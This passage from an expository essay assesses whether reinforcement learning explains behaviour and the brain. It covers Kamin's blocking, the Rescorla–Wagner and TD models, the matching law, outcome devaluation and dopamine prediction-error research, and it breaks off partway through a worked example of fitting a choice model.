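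No single experiment could refute the claim that reinforcement explains the whole mind. According to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, psychologists in Hull's tradition assumed that once they understood simple habits in isolation, they could use them to explain complex behaviour. The maze experiments did not establish this. If the proposed mechanism is as simple as Loosemore's single wire, however, the evidence from rats alone is enough to reject it.

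Meehl's weak law survives these findings. The Brelands relied on it to train thousands of animals, and food got their pigs to carry coins quickly for weeks before the drift began. Tolman and Honzik's rats also changed their behaviour as soon as food appeared, so reward determined what they did with knowledge they had gained without it. A model-based learner would do the same, and Sutton and Barto count model-based learning as reinforcement learning. No one in these disputes was looking for stored values or prediction errors in the brain, so the local claim that some circuit uses them was still open.

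## What did psychology keep after 1960, and was the failure total?

After psychologists rejected the strong law of effect, they still had to explain when reward teaches an animal something. The usual answer was that a cue and a reward only have to occur close together. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin, a psychologist at McMaster University in Canada, showed that this is not enough.

### Blocking

*Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (Kamin, 1967) describes hungry rats that pressed a bar for food. Now and then a signal came on for three minutes and ended with a brief shock. As the rats learned to fear the signal, they pressed less while it lasted. Kamin divided the number of presses during the signal by the total number during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the signal made no difference, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing during the signal.

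One group of rats had eight trials in which a light and a noise came on together before the shock. When Kamin then tested the light alone, the ratio was 0.05, so these rats feared it. Another group had the same eight trials, but only after sixteen trials in which the noise alone came before the shock. Their ratio for the light was 0.45, almost the same as the 0.44 for rats that had only had the noise before the shock. Learning about the noise had *blocked* learning about the light.

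Both groups had experienced the light with the shock eight times. A mechanism like the one Loosemore describes, which strengthens a link whenever two events coincide, would have made both groups equally afraid of the light.

Kamin first suspected that the noise held the rats' attention and kept them from noticing the light. But when he first added the light to the noise, 106 of 153 rats became less cautious than on the previous trial, and only 17 became more cautious. He concluded that they noticed the light but learned little about it because the shock did not surprise them. To test this, he made the shock four times as strong when he added the light, and the ratio for the light fell to 0.14. Rats that had the strong shock from the beginning still showed blocking, with a ratio of 0.36, so the change in the shock mattered more than its strength.

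Kamin was too confident when he called blocking robust and easy to reproduce. In 2016 Elisa Maes and colleagues reported fifteen experiments with rats and mice in which blocking did not appear. Many other laboratories have found it, so the effect is probably real but depends on conditions that researchers do not fully understand.

### The Rescorla–Wagner model

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, turned surprise into arithmetic. In their model each cue has a strength, and the animal's expectation is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. After each trial, every cue that was present changes by

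change in strength = learning rate × (outcome − sum of strengths)

The outcome can be food or a shock. The full model also has separate terms for how noticeable the cue and the outcome are, but a single learning rate of 0.2 is enough to show how it works.

| What happens on the trial | Expectation | Error | Change in the light's strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise already at 1, light new, outcome 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
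| Noise and light both new, outcome 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Noise already at 1, light new, outcome raised to 2 | 1 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Noise and light each trained separately to 1, outcome 1 | 2 | −1 | −0.2 |

The top row shows blocking. The noise already predicts the whole outcome, so there is no error and the light gains nothing. When both cues are new, each gains 0.2, and with more trials they share the prediction at about 0.5 each. Raising the outcome restores the error, as Kamin's stronger shock did.

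The bottom row is the most impressive because few people would have guessed the model's prediction. When two cues that each predict one pellet appear together and only one pellet follows, both should lose strength, even though the animal gets a reward every time. Experimenters have found this loss, and a theory in which reward can only strengthen a link cannot explain it.

The Rescorla-Wagner model spread beyond animal laboratories. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) lists applications to verbal learning, social psychology, category learning and colour aftereffects.

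The model also has clear failures. In *latent inhibition*, an animal that has encountered a cue many times with no consequence is later slow to learn what the cue predicts. In the model, the cue's value starts at 0 and stays there during these encounters, because nothing follows the cue and so the error is 0. The animal should therefore learn as fast as one that has never encountered the cue.

Another problem is that, according to Dudhabhate and Costa, rats learn about an added cue when the experimenter reduces the reward or changes its sensory qualities. A smaller reward gives a negative error, which should make the added cue a signal for less food. A different flavour of equal value should give no error, yet rats learn from the change, so they evidently notice more about an outcome than its value.

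Some psychologists concluded that experience changes how readily an animal learns about a cue. Pearce and Hall (1980) asked whether the outcome or the cue loses its effectiveness in blocking. If a cue loses effectiveness when nothing surprising follows it, that would explain latent inhibition. Kamin's rats learned a little about the light, but only on the first trial with both cues, which also fits this idea better than it fits Rescorla and Wagner's equation. However, in an eyeblink experiment, rabbits that had failed to learn about a blocked light later learned about it as fast as untrained rabbits, which suggests that the light had not lost its effectiveness.

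This work did not show what a strength physically is. As Dudhabhate and Costa point out, the model defines it only through the relation between the outcome and the animal's response. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, it could still be an intervening variable.

### The matching law

Richard Herrnstein, a colleague of Skinner's at Harvard, did without hidden strengths altogether. In 1961 he let pigeons choose between two keys, each of which made food available at unpredictable times. He kept the total at about 40 rewards an hour but varied how many came from each key. The birds divided their pecks in nearly the same proportion as the food:

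left pecks ÷ all pecks = left rewards ÷ all rewards

If a pigeon gets 30 rewards an hour from the left key and 10 from the right, it makes about three quarters of its pecks on the left. This is the *matching law*. It only describes behaviour, but it can be tested, since a pigeon that divided its pecks equally between these keys would refute it.

Later experiments found that many animals divide their choices more evenly than the law predicts. In 1974 William Baum proposed a version with two adjustable numbers, one for a bias towards either key and one for sensitivity to reward:

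left pecks ÷ right pecks = bias × (left rewards ÷ right rewards)^sensitivity

With no bias (a value of 1) and a sensitivity of 0.8, a three-to-one ratio of food in favour of the left leads to about 71% of pecks on the left instead of 75%. The extra numbers make the law easier to fit and harder to refute, but an experimenter can estimate them from some pairs of payoffs and then predict behaviour under others.

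The law does not specify the mechanism. If the pigeon makes 2,000 pecks an hour, 1,500 on the left key for 30 rewards and 500 on the right for 10, both keys yield one reward per 50 pecks. A bird that kept shifting towards the key with the better return per peck would stop at this point. A bird that always chose the key more likely to give a reward at that moment could divide its pecks in nearly the same way.

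On some combinations of schedules, pigeons would get more food by dividing their pecks differently, but they still tend to match. So the matching law can describe an animal's choices well even when those choices don't maximise reward.

### Outcome devaluation

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, at Cambridge, found a way to tell from behaviour alone whether a rat knows what its actions produce. In their 1981 experiments, hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet, while another kind arrived whatever they did. Adams and Dickinson then removed the lever and made each rat ill after it had eaten one of the two kinds. Finally, they returned the lever, which no longer produced anything. Rats that had come to dislike the pellet they used to work for pressed less than rats that had come to dislike the free one.

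The lever delivered no pellets during the test, so the rats could not learn by trial and error that pressing now produced food they disliked. Pressing had never led to illness either. The connection in Thorndike's theory contains no information about food, so both groups should have pressed equally. Like a model-based learner, the rats seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever gives this pellet and that this pellet is now bad.

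But Thorndike's kind of habit exists too. In 1982 Adams reported that rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less once the reward was devalued, whereas rats that had made 500 went on pressing as before. An action can apparently begin as a means to a known outcome and become a habit. How readily this happens in people is less certain. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to create such habits in human volunteers through extra training.

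Devaluation cannot show whether a habit involves a stored value, because a model-free learner with a high value for pressing and a simple stimulus–response connection would both make the rat keep pressing the lever after the reward is devalued. The experiment does refute any theory in which *all* rewarded action depends on stimulus–response connections, including the mechanism that Loosemore describes.

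### From conditioning to temporal-difference learning

The mathematics of conditioning reached AI partly through Harry Klopf, a US Air Force researcher. In the early 1970s he complained that people building learning machines had concentrated on machines that are corrected with the right answers and neglected machines that try to obtain something. He suggested that even a single neuron works to increase its excitation and reduce its inhibition, as an animal seeks pleasure and avoids pain.

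Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto took up Klopf's ideas at the University of Massachusetts. In 1981 they published a model of a neuron-like unit in *Psychological Review*. They noted that Rescorla and Wagner's equation was essentially a rule that two engineers, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, had published in 1960 for adaptive circuits. But Rescorla and Wagner's equation treats a whole trial as a single event, so it cannot represent what happens between the cue and the reward. Sutton and Barto's unit kept a fading trace of recent cues and learned from moment-to-moment changes in its own output. Over the following years they developed the model into TD learning.

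By taking account of time within a trial, TD learning can explain a result that Pavlov had already studied. Suppose that a tone predicts food with a value of 1, and that a light is then presented before the tone, without food. Animals often come to respond to the light. Rescorla and Wagner's equation treats the light and tone as one trial with an expectation of 1 and an outcome of 0, so the light's value should fall below zero. In TD learning, the change from light to tone raises the prediction from 0 to 1, and this positive error gives the light value. If food never returns, the tone loses its value and the light eventually does too.

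*Learning to predict*, a chapter of a neuroscience textbook, uses simple reinforcement-learning algorithms like this one to explain many aspects of conditioning. *The close link between artificial intelligence and associative learning in pigeons* (2025) traces AI's concept of reinforcement directly to Skinner's school, which is only partly right. Skinner made "reinforcement" famous, but the prediction error came from research on Pavlovian conditioning, and it is the sort of hidden quantity that Skinner wanted psychologists to avoid. Barto recalls that reinforcement learning stayed on the margin of AI research until fairly recently.

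### How TD learning deals with delay

TD learning also partly answers Loosemore's objection that rewards can come too late to strengthen the right action. Suppose a cue leads to a middle state, which leads to a reward of 1. The learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting, and both values start at 0.

| Trial | Value of the cue afterwards | Value of the middle state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
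| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

On the first trial, the cue leads to a state that is still worth nothing, so the cue's value does not change. The middle state's value then moves halfway to 1. On the second trial, the cue leads to a state worth 0.5, and the cue's value moves halfway to that. The cue can gain value without being close to the reward because its value moves toward that of the next state. Unlike Hull's and Spence's explanations of delayed reward, TD learning specifies how much value each event along the way gains and when.

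This works well for a rat that runs the same maze every day, but much less well for Loosemore's student, who goes to college once. Value moves back one state per trial here, so in a chain of ten states the earliest state's value does not change until the tenth trial. A fading trace of earlier states lets a single reward change many of their values at once, but if the trace shrinks by a tenth at each step, only about 0.00003 of it is left after the first 100 of the student's 58,000 choices. The discount factor would have to be above 0.99998 per step for a reward at the end of the decade to keep even half its weight.

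The student could instead value college before any job arrives, based on its similarity to earlier experiences or on what parents and teachers say about it. But much then depends on how the student divides life into situations, recognises which ones are alike and understands advice. The TD equation corrects the values of states but doesn't define the states, compare them or interpret advice, so Loosemore's point about extra machinery still applies to decisions of this kind.

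### "Tried for 30 years"

Loosemore did not say which thirty years he meant, but they were probably about 1930 to 1960. Leahey dates the behaviourist schools to that period in *The Mythical Revolutions of American Psychology* (1992). In *Behaviourism and the mechanization of the mind* (2006), Lecas calls behaviourism the mainstream of experimental psychology in the same decades.

Psychology as a whole, however, never devoted itself to testing reinforcement. In *The Rise and Fall of Behaviorism*, Braat, Engelen and colleagues (2020) analysed 119,278 psychology papers from 1920 to 1970. For each decade they took about 200 of the most-cited authors and grouped them by how often papers cited them together. The groups that contained the behaviourists never held more than 28% of these authors. In every decade, a larger group consisted mainly of psychologists who measured personality and mental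 abilities. The behaviourist groups also included Tolman and some of the movement's critics, so the share working on Hull's mechanism must have been smaller than 28%.

Behaviourist work continued after 1960. The behaviourist group's share of the leading authors was 28% in the 1940s, 27% in the 1950s and 28% in the 1960s. Its citations nearly doubled from the 1950s to the 1960s, as the whole field grew. Its most-cited member in the 1960s was Spence, who worked in Hull's tradition.

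These counts end in 1970, and they measure attention rather than agreement, because a paper that attacks Hull also cites him. Braat and colleagues describe an earlier study by Richard Robins and others that followed psychology into the 1990s and found behaviourism losing ground to cognitive psychology. Staddon quotes a psychologist who joked in 1989 that the stimulus–response theorists had once formed the government and were now the loyal opposition. An article in The Psychologist argues that Skinner's movement, by contrast, has grown since the 1950s, though in relative isolation from the rest of the field.

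Leahey doubts that failed experiments caused the change. He found that early cognitive psychologists, interviewed years later, talked about good experiments and solid data but not about puzzles the behaviourists couldn't solve. Much of the pressure came from linguistics and computer science. This makes the usual story, that the theory collapsed under the evidence, less convincing. Brogden's experiments with dogs still refute the strong law of effect, whether or not they contributed to the change.

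Another part of Leahey's history supports Loosemore's claim that some of the machinery behaviourists added to their theories led into cognitive psychology. By the 1950s, some stimulus–response theorists were placing chains of unobserved responses between what a person perceives and does. Many early cognitive psychologists were these theorists or their students, and the computer gave them a better language for such inner steps. Leahey also traces a separate line, from Thorndike through Hull to the researchers who revived neural networks in the 1980s.

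Loosemore's verdict is right about Hull's system, since psychologists no longer use its equations as a general theory of behaviour. It is also right about a mechanism that changes links by coincidence alone and controls everything the animal does. Blocking counts against the claim that coincidence alone is enough, and devaluation counts against the claim that the mechanism controls all behaviour.

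Research on conditioning outlived Hull's system, so "it never worked" is wrong as a judgement on reinforcement learning in general. The field's most successful model of learning appeared in 1972, about twelve years after the supposed thirty-year trial had ended. In that model, learning depends on prediction error rather than on cue and reward simply occurring together, and the model correctly predicted that a cue could lose strength while reward continued. The failure of Hull's system could not have tested that idea, because in his equations a rewarded habit never gets weaker.

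## Does the brain contain the parts of a reinforcement-learning algorithm?

In Rescorla and Wagner's model, the prediction error was a quantity in an equation about behaviour. In the 1990s neuroscientists found something very like it in the firing of neurons that release dopamine. The *dopamine prediction-error hypothesis* holds that brief bursts and pauses in this firing are the prediction error of TD learning, and that the brain uses them to correct its predictions of reward. This hypothesis is the strongest case that reinforcement learning is a mechanism in the brain as well as a description of behaviour.

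### Bursts and pauses

Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey learned to touch a lever when a small light came on, for a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired at the light instead and no longer reacted to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got nothing, the neurons' firing fell below its usual rate at the moment the juice would have come.

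Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) showed in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that TD learning produces the same patterns. Suppose the juice is worth 1, there is no discounting, and the light comes without warning, so the monkey expects nothing just before it.

| Event | Reward | Expected from now on | Expected just before | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
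| Light, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Juice, after training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No juice when it is due | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Between 55 and 80% of the recorded dopamine neurons showed these responses. They reacted in the same way to apple and to juice, but not to a puff of air on the hand. When the juice came half a second earlier or later than usual, the neurons again responded to it with a burst.

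Schultz and colleagues also listed what a brain would need to use such an error: a measure of reward, a signal for how the prediction is changing, a place to add the two, and a way for the result to alter the connections that make the prediction. They proposed that dopamine neurons do the adding, but the recordings showed the neurons' output, not how the brain calculates it or whether the brain learns from it.

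The proposal had other gaps. To explain the well-timed pause, the model represented the light with a separate signal for each moment after it came on, although almost nothing was known about how brains track such intervals. A single number also doesn't specify what kind of reward has arrived, and Schultz and colleagues warned that an animal learning from that number alone might approach food when it was thirsty.

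### An artificial prediction error

Kamin's blocking experiment offers a way to test whether dopamine causes learning. If rats learn little about an added cue because the expected reward causes no prediction error, an artificial error should restore the learning. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) created that error with *optogenetics*, in which researchers give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein and then make them fire with a laser.

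The rats first had 14 or 15 sessions in which a sound meant that they could get sugar water from a port in the wall. For four more days a flashing light accompanied the sound, and one group received one second of dopamine stimulation with each serving. One control group got the laser but lacked the protein, and another got the stimulation between trials. The next day the flashing light came on without the sound, sugar water or laser. On the first trial, the rats that had received stimulation with their sugar water spent more time at the port than either control group. The difference was weaker over all three test trials and narrowly missed statistical significance.

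Steinberg and colleagues also tested whether the stimulation had only made the sugar water more attractive. They stimulated the rats' brains while the rats drank one of two equally popular flavours, and the rats did not come to prefer that flavour. *Dopamine and learning*, a commentary by Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025), describes a newer experiment that led to the same conclusion, that dopamine drives learning by producing an error and not simply by making the reward seem better.

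Steinberg and colleagues also replaced the sugar water with plain water, or with nothing. Stimulation when the rats expected sugar slowed the decline in their response to the sound but did not prevent it. Other researchers have done the reverse by inhibiting dopamine neurons, which, according to Dudhabhate and Costa, mimics a negative prediction error.

These results are much stronger evidence than a good fit to data, because the hypothesis correctly predicted that a burst at a specific moment would restore a specific kind of learning. The same stimulation at other times did not restore it. But Rescorla and Wagner's simpler error would also predict the unblocking, so the experiment does not show that the brain compares successive predictions as TD learning does.

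### A circuit that subtracts

Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked for that comparison in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*. They studied the connections between dopamine neurons and the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. Because natural rewards set off learning all over the brain, they replaced the reward with a laser that stimulated the dopamine neurons' axons, the fibres that carry their signals, in the nucleus accumbens. They adjusted the laser's strength until it triggered about as much dopamine release as a droplet of water would.

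Mice smelled an odour for one second and, on three quarters of trials, received the stimulation half a second later. Nothing followed a second odour. Over many days, the mice's dopamine neurons developed the same patterns as those in Schultz's monkeys. They responded to the odour that predicted stimulation, fired below their usual rate when the stimulation failed to come, and responded less to predicted stimulation.

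The stimulation also changed neurons in the nucleus accumbens that carry one type of dopamine receptor, D1. These *D1 neurons* began to respond more strongly to the predictive odour, but not to the dopamine itself. A stored value should behave this way, because it predicts the outcome and does not react to it. Neurons with a different dopamine receptor, D2, did not change in this way.

This suggested a loop. Dopamine strengthens the D1 neurons' response to the odour, and the D1 neurons in turn influence the dopamine neurons. To test the return path, Campbell and colleagues took mice that had learned nothing about odours and drove their D1 neurons directly with seven patterns of laser pulses, including steady trains at different strengths and ramps up and down. If the circuit performs TD learning's subtraction, each pattern should produce a specific dopamine response. When time runs continuously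 and no reward arrives, the TD error is

error = rate of change of V + ln(γ) × V

Here V is the activity of the D1 neurons, standing in for value. If γ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and only changes in V matter. A steady train of pulses would then cause a burst when it starts, a dip when it stops, and nothing in between. If γ is 0.53 per second, its logarithm is about −0.63, so a steady V of 1 should hold dopamine 0.63 below its baseline, and a V of 2 should hold it 1.27 below.

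The dopamine neurons did burst at the start and dip at the end. In between, their firing settled below baseline, and stronger stimulation lowered it further. The burst was surprising because D1 neurons inhibit the cells they connect to, and some connect directly to dopamine neurons. They probably also inhibit other cells that normally inhibit the dopamine neurons, but the exact route is unknown.

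Campbell and colleagues described the whole transformation from D1 activity to dopamine release as a filter with a quick positive phase and a delayed negative one. The filter adds the current activity of the D1 neurons and subtracts their activity from a moment earlier. The balance between the phases sets the discount factor, with a larger negative phase meaning steeper discounting. When the model was fitted to part of the data, it accounted for 81% of the variation in dopamine release in the rest. Removing the subtraction made the fit worse, and repeating it brought no improvement.

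The estimated discount factor was 0.53 per second, so a reward two seconds away would have 28% of its immediate value. An earlier experiment, in which mice waited for rewards after a cue, gave a similar estimate of 0.56. But another gave about 0.9, so the agreement may be partly luck.

In one of the experiments, which used real rewards, thirsty mice learned that an odour came before water, and then received an injection that silenced the same part of the nucleus accumbens. Their dopamine neurons then responded less to the odour and much more to the water it predicted, while their response to unexpected water did not change. The neurons behaved as if the expectation of water had gone, as they should if the silenced cells had supplied that expectation.

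### What the circuit experiments leave out

The responses that the mice learned from laser stimulation were only about 5% as large as their response to unexpected water. Campbell and colleagues suggest this was because the stimulation was too local or lacked something that normally accompanies a reward. The learning could be real but too weak to matter much. The mice did move their faces more after the predictive odour, but in some of them the neurons' responses changed without any detectable change in movement.

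The experiment also included no choices. In the news article *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026), Kauê Costa, who was not involved in the study, said that showing an effect on choices would strengthen the case. Costa also said that other brain regions could have contributed because the mice were awake. Nathaniel Daw, another outside researcher, called the study beautiful but said that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value. In the odour experiment, the laser replaced that step. The study was available only as a preprint when Mesa wrote about it in June 2026.

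### Looking back from the reward

TD learning works forwards, from a cue to the reward that usually follows. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed that animals instead start from the reward and look back for its cause. Their model is called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), short for adjusted net contingency for causal relations.

Suppose an hour contains 1,000 short intervals. A bell rings in 50 of them, food arrives 40 times, and the bell comes just before 36 of those deliveries. Looking back, the animal finds the bell before 90% of the food, although it rings in only 5% of the intervals, so the bell is a plausible cause. Bayes' rule turns this into a prediction that food follows a bell with probability 0.9 × 40/50, or 72%. In ANCCR, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, such as food, or a bell that has turned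 out to cause food.

The two models usually predict similar dopamine signals, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests in which the predictions should differ. In one, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random, about every 12 seconds. If dopamine signals reward prediction error, the response should be largest at the start and shrink a little as the mouse comes to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the response grew, even though the mice licked eagerly from the first drop.

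In another test, mice had learned that sugar followed a tone by three seconds, and the experimenters lengthened the delay to nine. The mice soon adjusted their licking. If the brain discounted later rewards, the tone should have lost value and triggered less dopamine, but the dopamine response hardly changed. In a separate experiment, the experimenters trained mice on a sequence of one cue, a second cue and then sugar, and suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the sugar arrived. This prevented learning in their simulations of TD learning, but all the real mice learned.

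ANCCR fitted all eleven results better than the standard TD models did. But a TD model needs a list of *states*, the situations that the animal tells apart, and nobody knows what states a mouse uses. Jeong and colleagues admit that some other list might make TD learning fit their data. They regard that as a fault in the theory, since TD learning would be impossible to refute if researchers could choose any states they liked. Vijay Namboodiri, who led the work, develops this criticism in The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*. He argues that TD learning has become a family of models, and that researchers credit the whole family when one model succeeds but blame only that model when it fails.

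The epicycle objection is most serious here, because it concerns a theory of mechanism that researchers are actively using. In The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, Naoshige Uchida, whose laboratory carried out Campbell's experiments, accepts that TD learning is a broad class but thinks Jeong tested only rather simple members of it. Leaving out a reward that was 90% likely causes a deeper dip in dopamine activity than leaving out one that was 10% likely, and Uchida finds that ANCCR can reproduce this only with extra, untested assumptions.

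Experiments that weaken the link between a cue and a reward, by also giving the reward without the cue, have not settled this question. *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies* (Janak, 2023) reported that a model of causal learning accounted for dopamine signals in rats better than a standard reinforcement-learning model. *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) used a similar task with mice and concluded that forward-looking predictions explain both the dopamine signals and the behaviour.

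Campbell's experiment avoids part of this dispute. The experimenters drove the D1 neurons with a laser, so they chose the input and did not have to guess which states the mouse was using. This made the negative plateau a fairly strict test of the subtraction. Namboodiri told Mesa that the findings do not completely rule out ANCCR, which also calculates a difference. If ANCCR is right, TD learning is the wrong algorithm, but the brain still contains a mechanism that uses rewards to determine what to learn.

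### Dopamine that climbs towards a goal

In 2013 researchers found that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rises steadily as animals approach a reward they fully expect. If dopamine signals prediction error, these *ramps* should not occur, because a fully expected reward should cause no error on the way to it. The values of places rise towards the reward, but moving between them causes no error if the values are correct. Suppose that γ is 0.5 and that three places in a row lead to a reward of 1. Their correct values are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the error on reaching the second place is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0, and the error on reaching the third is also 0. Learning should also remove any error near the goal, because the error raises the value of the place before, which makes the error smaller on the next approach.

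Some researchers concluded that dopamine signals value itself. Uchida's group tested this by suddenly moving mice along a virtual track. Dopamine rose briefly when mice jumped towards the reward and fell briefly when they jumped away, as expected if it signals *changes* in value. Jeong and colleagues think that their model, ANCCR, can explain dopamine ramps, the gradual rises seen as animals approach a reward. But in The Transmitter, Uchida reports that signals generated with their code did not match the responses to the jumps.

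If ramps are errors, something must prevent learning from removing them. Dudhabhate and Costa describe one solution, in which the brain measures nearness to the goal on a curve that steepens towards the goal. Suppose this curve fixes the three values at 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The errors are then 0.05 and 0.2, so they rise towards the goal, and learning cannot remove them unless the curve changes.

A 2026 model explains ramps with two estimates of value. One is stored and changes slowly through TD learning, and the animal infers the other from its knowledge of where the goal is. The model calculates the error by comparing a mixture of both estimates for the next place with only the stored estimate for the present one. Early in training, the stored values are all close to 0, while the inferred ones may already be 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If the mixture weights the two estimates equally, the errors are 0.125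 and 0.25. They fade as the stored values approach the inferred ones.

This fits two earlier findings. Ramps shrink over long training and return when the experimenters swap the rewards. Also, after a rat finds a reward at some location, the ramp is higher on its next visit, even if it takes a different route. A purely model-free learner would not have raised the values along a path it had not just used. But the model was built with these results in mind, and its predictions still need testing. One is that silencing the connection from the frontal cortex to the dopamine neurons should abolish the ramps.

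If the model is right, the brain updates its stored values partly by using a map of the environment, and the dopamine system is involved in both model-free and model-based learning. Each explanation keeps the prediction error but adds something to it. Namboodiri objects that no single version of TD learning accounts for all the findings that researchers have explained with its different versions.

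### Errors about things that are not rewards

Brogden's dogs learned to connect a bell with a light when neither led to anything. A pure *reward* prediction error should play no part in such learning. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine while rats learned in a similar way. They found that it tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as reward.

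In 2020 Melissa Sharpe and colleagues tested what rats learn from an artificial burst of dopamine. In the three experiments of *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, they stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned that one event followed another. The rats connected the earlier cues with whatever came next, whether that was a reward or another neutral cue, but the earlier cues did not become valuable in themselves. The light in Steinberg's experiment may therefore have made the rats expect sugar water specifically, not just something good. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information* (Kahnt and Schoenbaum, 2025) reviews this role of dopamine in learning beyond value.

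Dopamine in the tail of the striatum seems to signal errors in predicting the animal's own actions. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, argue that this signal works alongside reward prediction errors. It could strengthen whatever an animal repeatedly does in a situation, regardless of reward, much as Thorndike proposed in his law of exercise.

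These findings support the idea of a teaching signal but are evidence that it isn't only about reward. They are compatible with Campbell's circuit, which subtracted one moment's activity from the next even when the laser patterns could not have meant anything to the mouse. Whether the result of this subtraction is a reward prediction error depends on what the D1 neurons represent. The silencing experiment suggests they represented expected water in that task, but they could represent other things elsewhere.

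### Learning or moving?

A mouse that expects a reward also leans and licks, so a dopamine signal for movement could be mistaken for a signal for surprise. In *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) held mice's heads still and measured the small forces the mice exerted. Some dopamine neurons fired when a mouse pushed forward and others when it pushed backward, whether or not it expected a reward. Force and licking accounted for the changes in firing that other researchers had attributed to the size, likelihood or absence of a reward. Stimulating or inhibiting the neurons changed how the mice moved at that moment but did not affect their learning.

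This strongly challenges recordings such as Schultz's, which cannot distinguish between the two explanations unless someone also measures the movements. It explains Steinberg's results less well, because the stimulated rats behaved differently a day later, with the laser off. Campbell and colleagues also filmed their mice and found that silencing the nucleus accumbens increased mouth movements after both expected and unexpected water, but raised the dopamine response only to expected water.

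Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, combine the two views in a model where a dopamine error both changes what the animal will predict next time and directly drives its response now. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far. If it is right, a change in behaviour during stimulation is poor evidence of learning, and researchers have to test the animal later, as Steinberg did.

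Dopamine neurons can also learn to respond to a cue without a matching change in behaviour. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, some mice heard a cue about once a minute and got a reward after only half of the cues. Two of the ten never learned to lick in anticipation of the reward, but their dopamine neurons still came to respond to the cue.

### How far the circuit reaches

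In 2015 Loosemore called the evidence for reinforcement learning in the brain "very poor indeed". That was too harsh even then, two years after Steinberg's experiment, and it is now wrong about the local claim. In mice, researchers have identified cells whose activity behaves like a value, a pathway that subtracts successive values, and a dopamine signal that alters the value cells. They have intervened on all of these and seen specific effects. The comparison with rival theories is less settled. The subtraction is well supported, but ANCCR and the findings on neutral cues leave doubt about what the circuit learns in ordinary life. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, say the original hypothesis is probably too simple.

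The hypothesis also applies to only some dopamine neurons. Dopamine neurons that connect to different brain regions differ in their genes and activity, and many do not signal anything like a reward prediction error. Dudhabhate and Costa locate the clearest examples of this signal in the pathway to the nucleus accumbens, where most of these experiments took place.

Still, Loosemore expected local reinforcement learning to be feasible only at about the level of a reflex, but this circuit is in the striatum, which takes part in motivation and goal-directed behaviour. Campbell and colleagues found the same kind of subtraction in two other parts of the striatum, so the subtraction may serve several kinds of learning.

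None of this shows that the circuit controls the whole mind. The circuit experiments did not look for a policy that turns values into choices, and the circuit depends on other parts of the brain to work out what situation the animal is in. In the last stage of the experiment by Costa and colleagues, dopamine reflected a value that the rats had to infer from earlier learning, and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, supported that inference. Uchida told Mesa that reward learning has mechanisms other than TD learning, and that some reward learning may not depend on dopamine.

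The discount factor is another limit, because at 0.53 per second a reward half a minute away is worth about five billionths of an immediate one. Even at 0.9 it is worth only about 4%. The estimates for the other parts of the striatum were somewhat closer to 1, though not significantly so. Values that fade this fast can help a mouse follow an odour to water, but they can't guide a choice with distant rewards, such as Loosemore's student choosing college.

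## If a reinforcement-learning model fits human choices, what has been shown?

Neuroscientists can seldom use a laser to activate chosen neurons in people, so most claims about human reinforcement learning rest on their choices. Volunteers repeatedly choose between a few options for points or money, and researchers look for the learning model that best predicts those choices. The fitted model includes numbers called "learning rate" and "prediction error", and those names make it easy to mistake the numbers for measurements of the brain.

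### Fitting a model

Suppose that a player has two slot machines, A and B. A simple model keeps a value for each machine and corrects the value of the chosen one by the learning rate times the prediction error. People sometimes pick the machine with the lower value, so the model also needs a *noise* parameter. The usual choice rule, called softmax, is

probability of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(value of A − value of B) / noise))

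If A is worth 0.2 more than B, the chance of choosing A is 98% with a noise of 0.05 but only 60% with a noise of 0.5.

Fitting means finding the parameters that make the player's choices most probable. Say the player chooses A and wins 1, chooses A again and wins nothing, then switches to B. Both values start at 0 and the noise is 0.5.

| Choice | Probability if the learning rate is 0.2 | Probability if the learning rate is 0.8 |
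|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A again, after winning | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| B, after winning nothing | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| All three | 0.126 | 0.175 |

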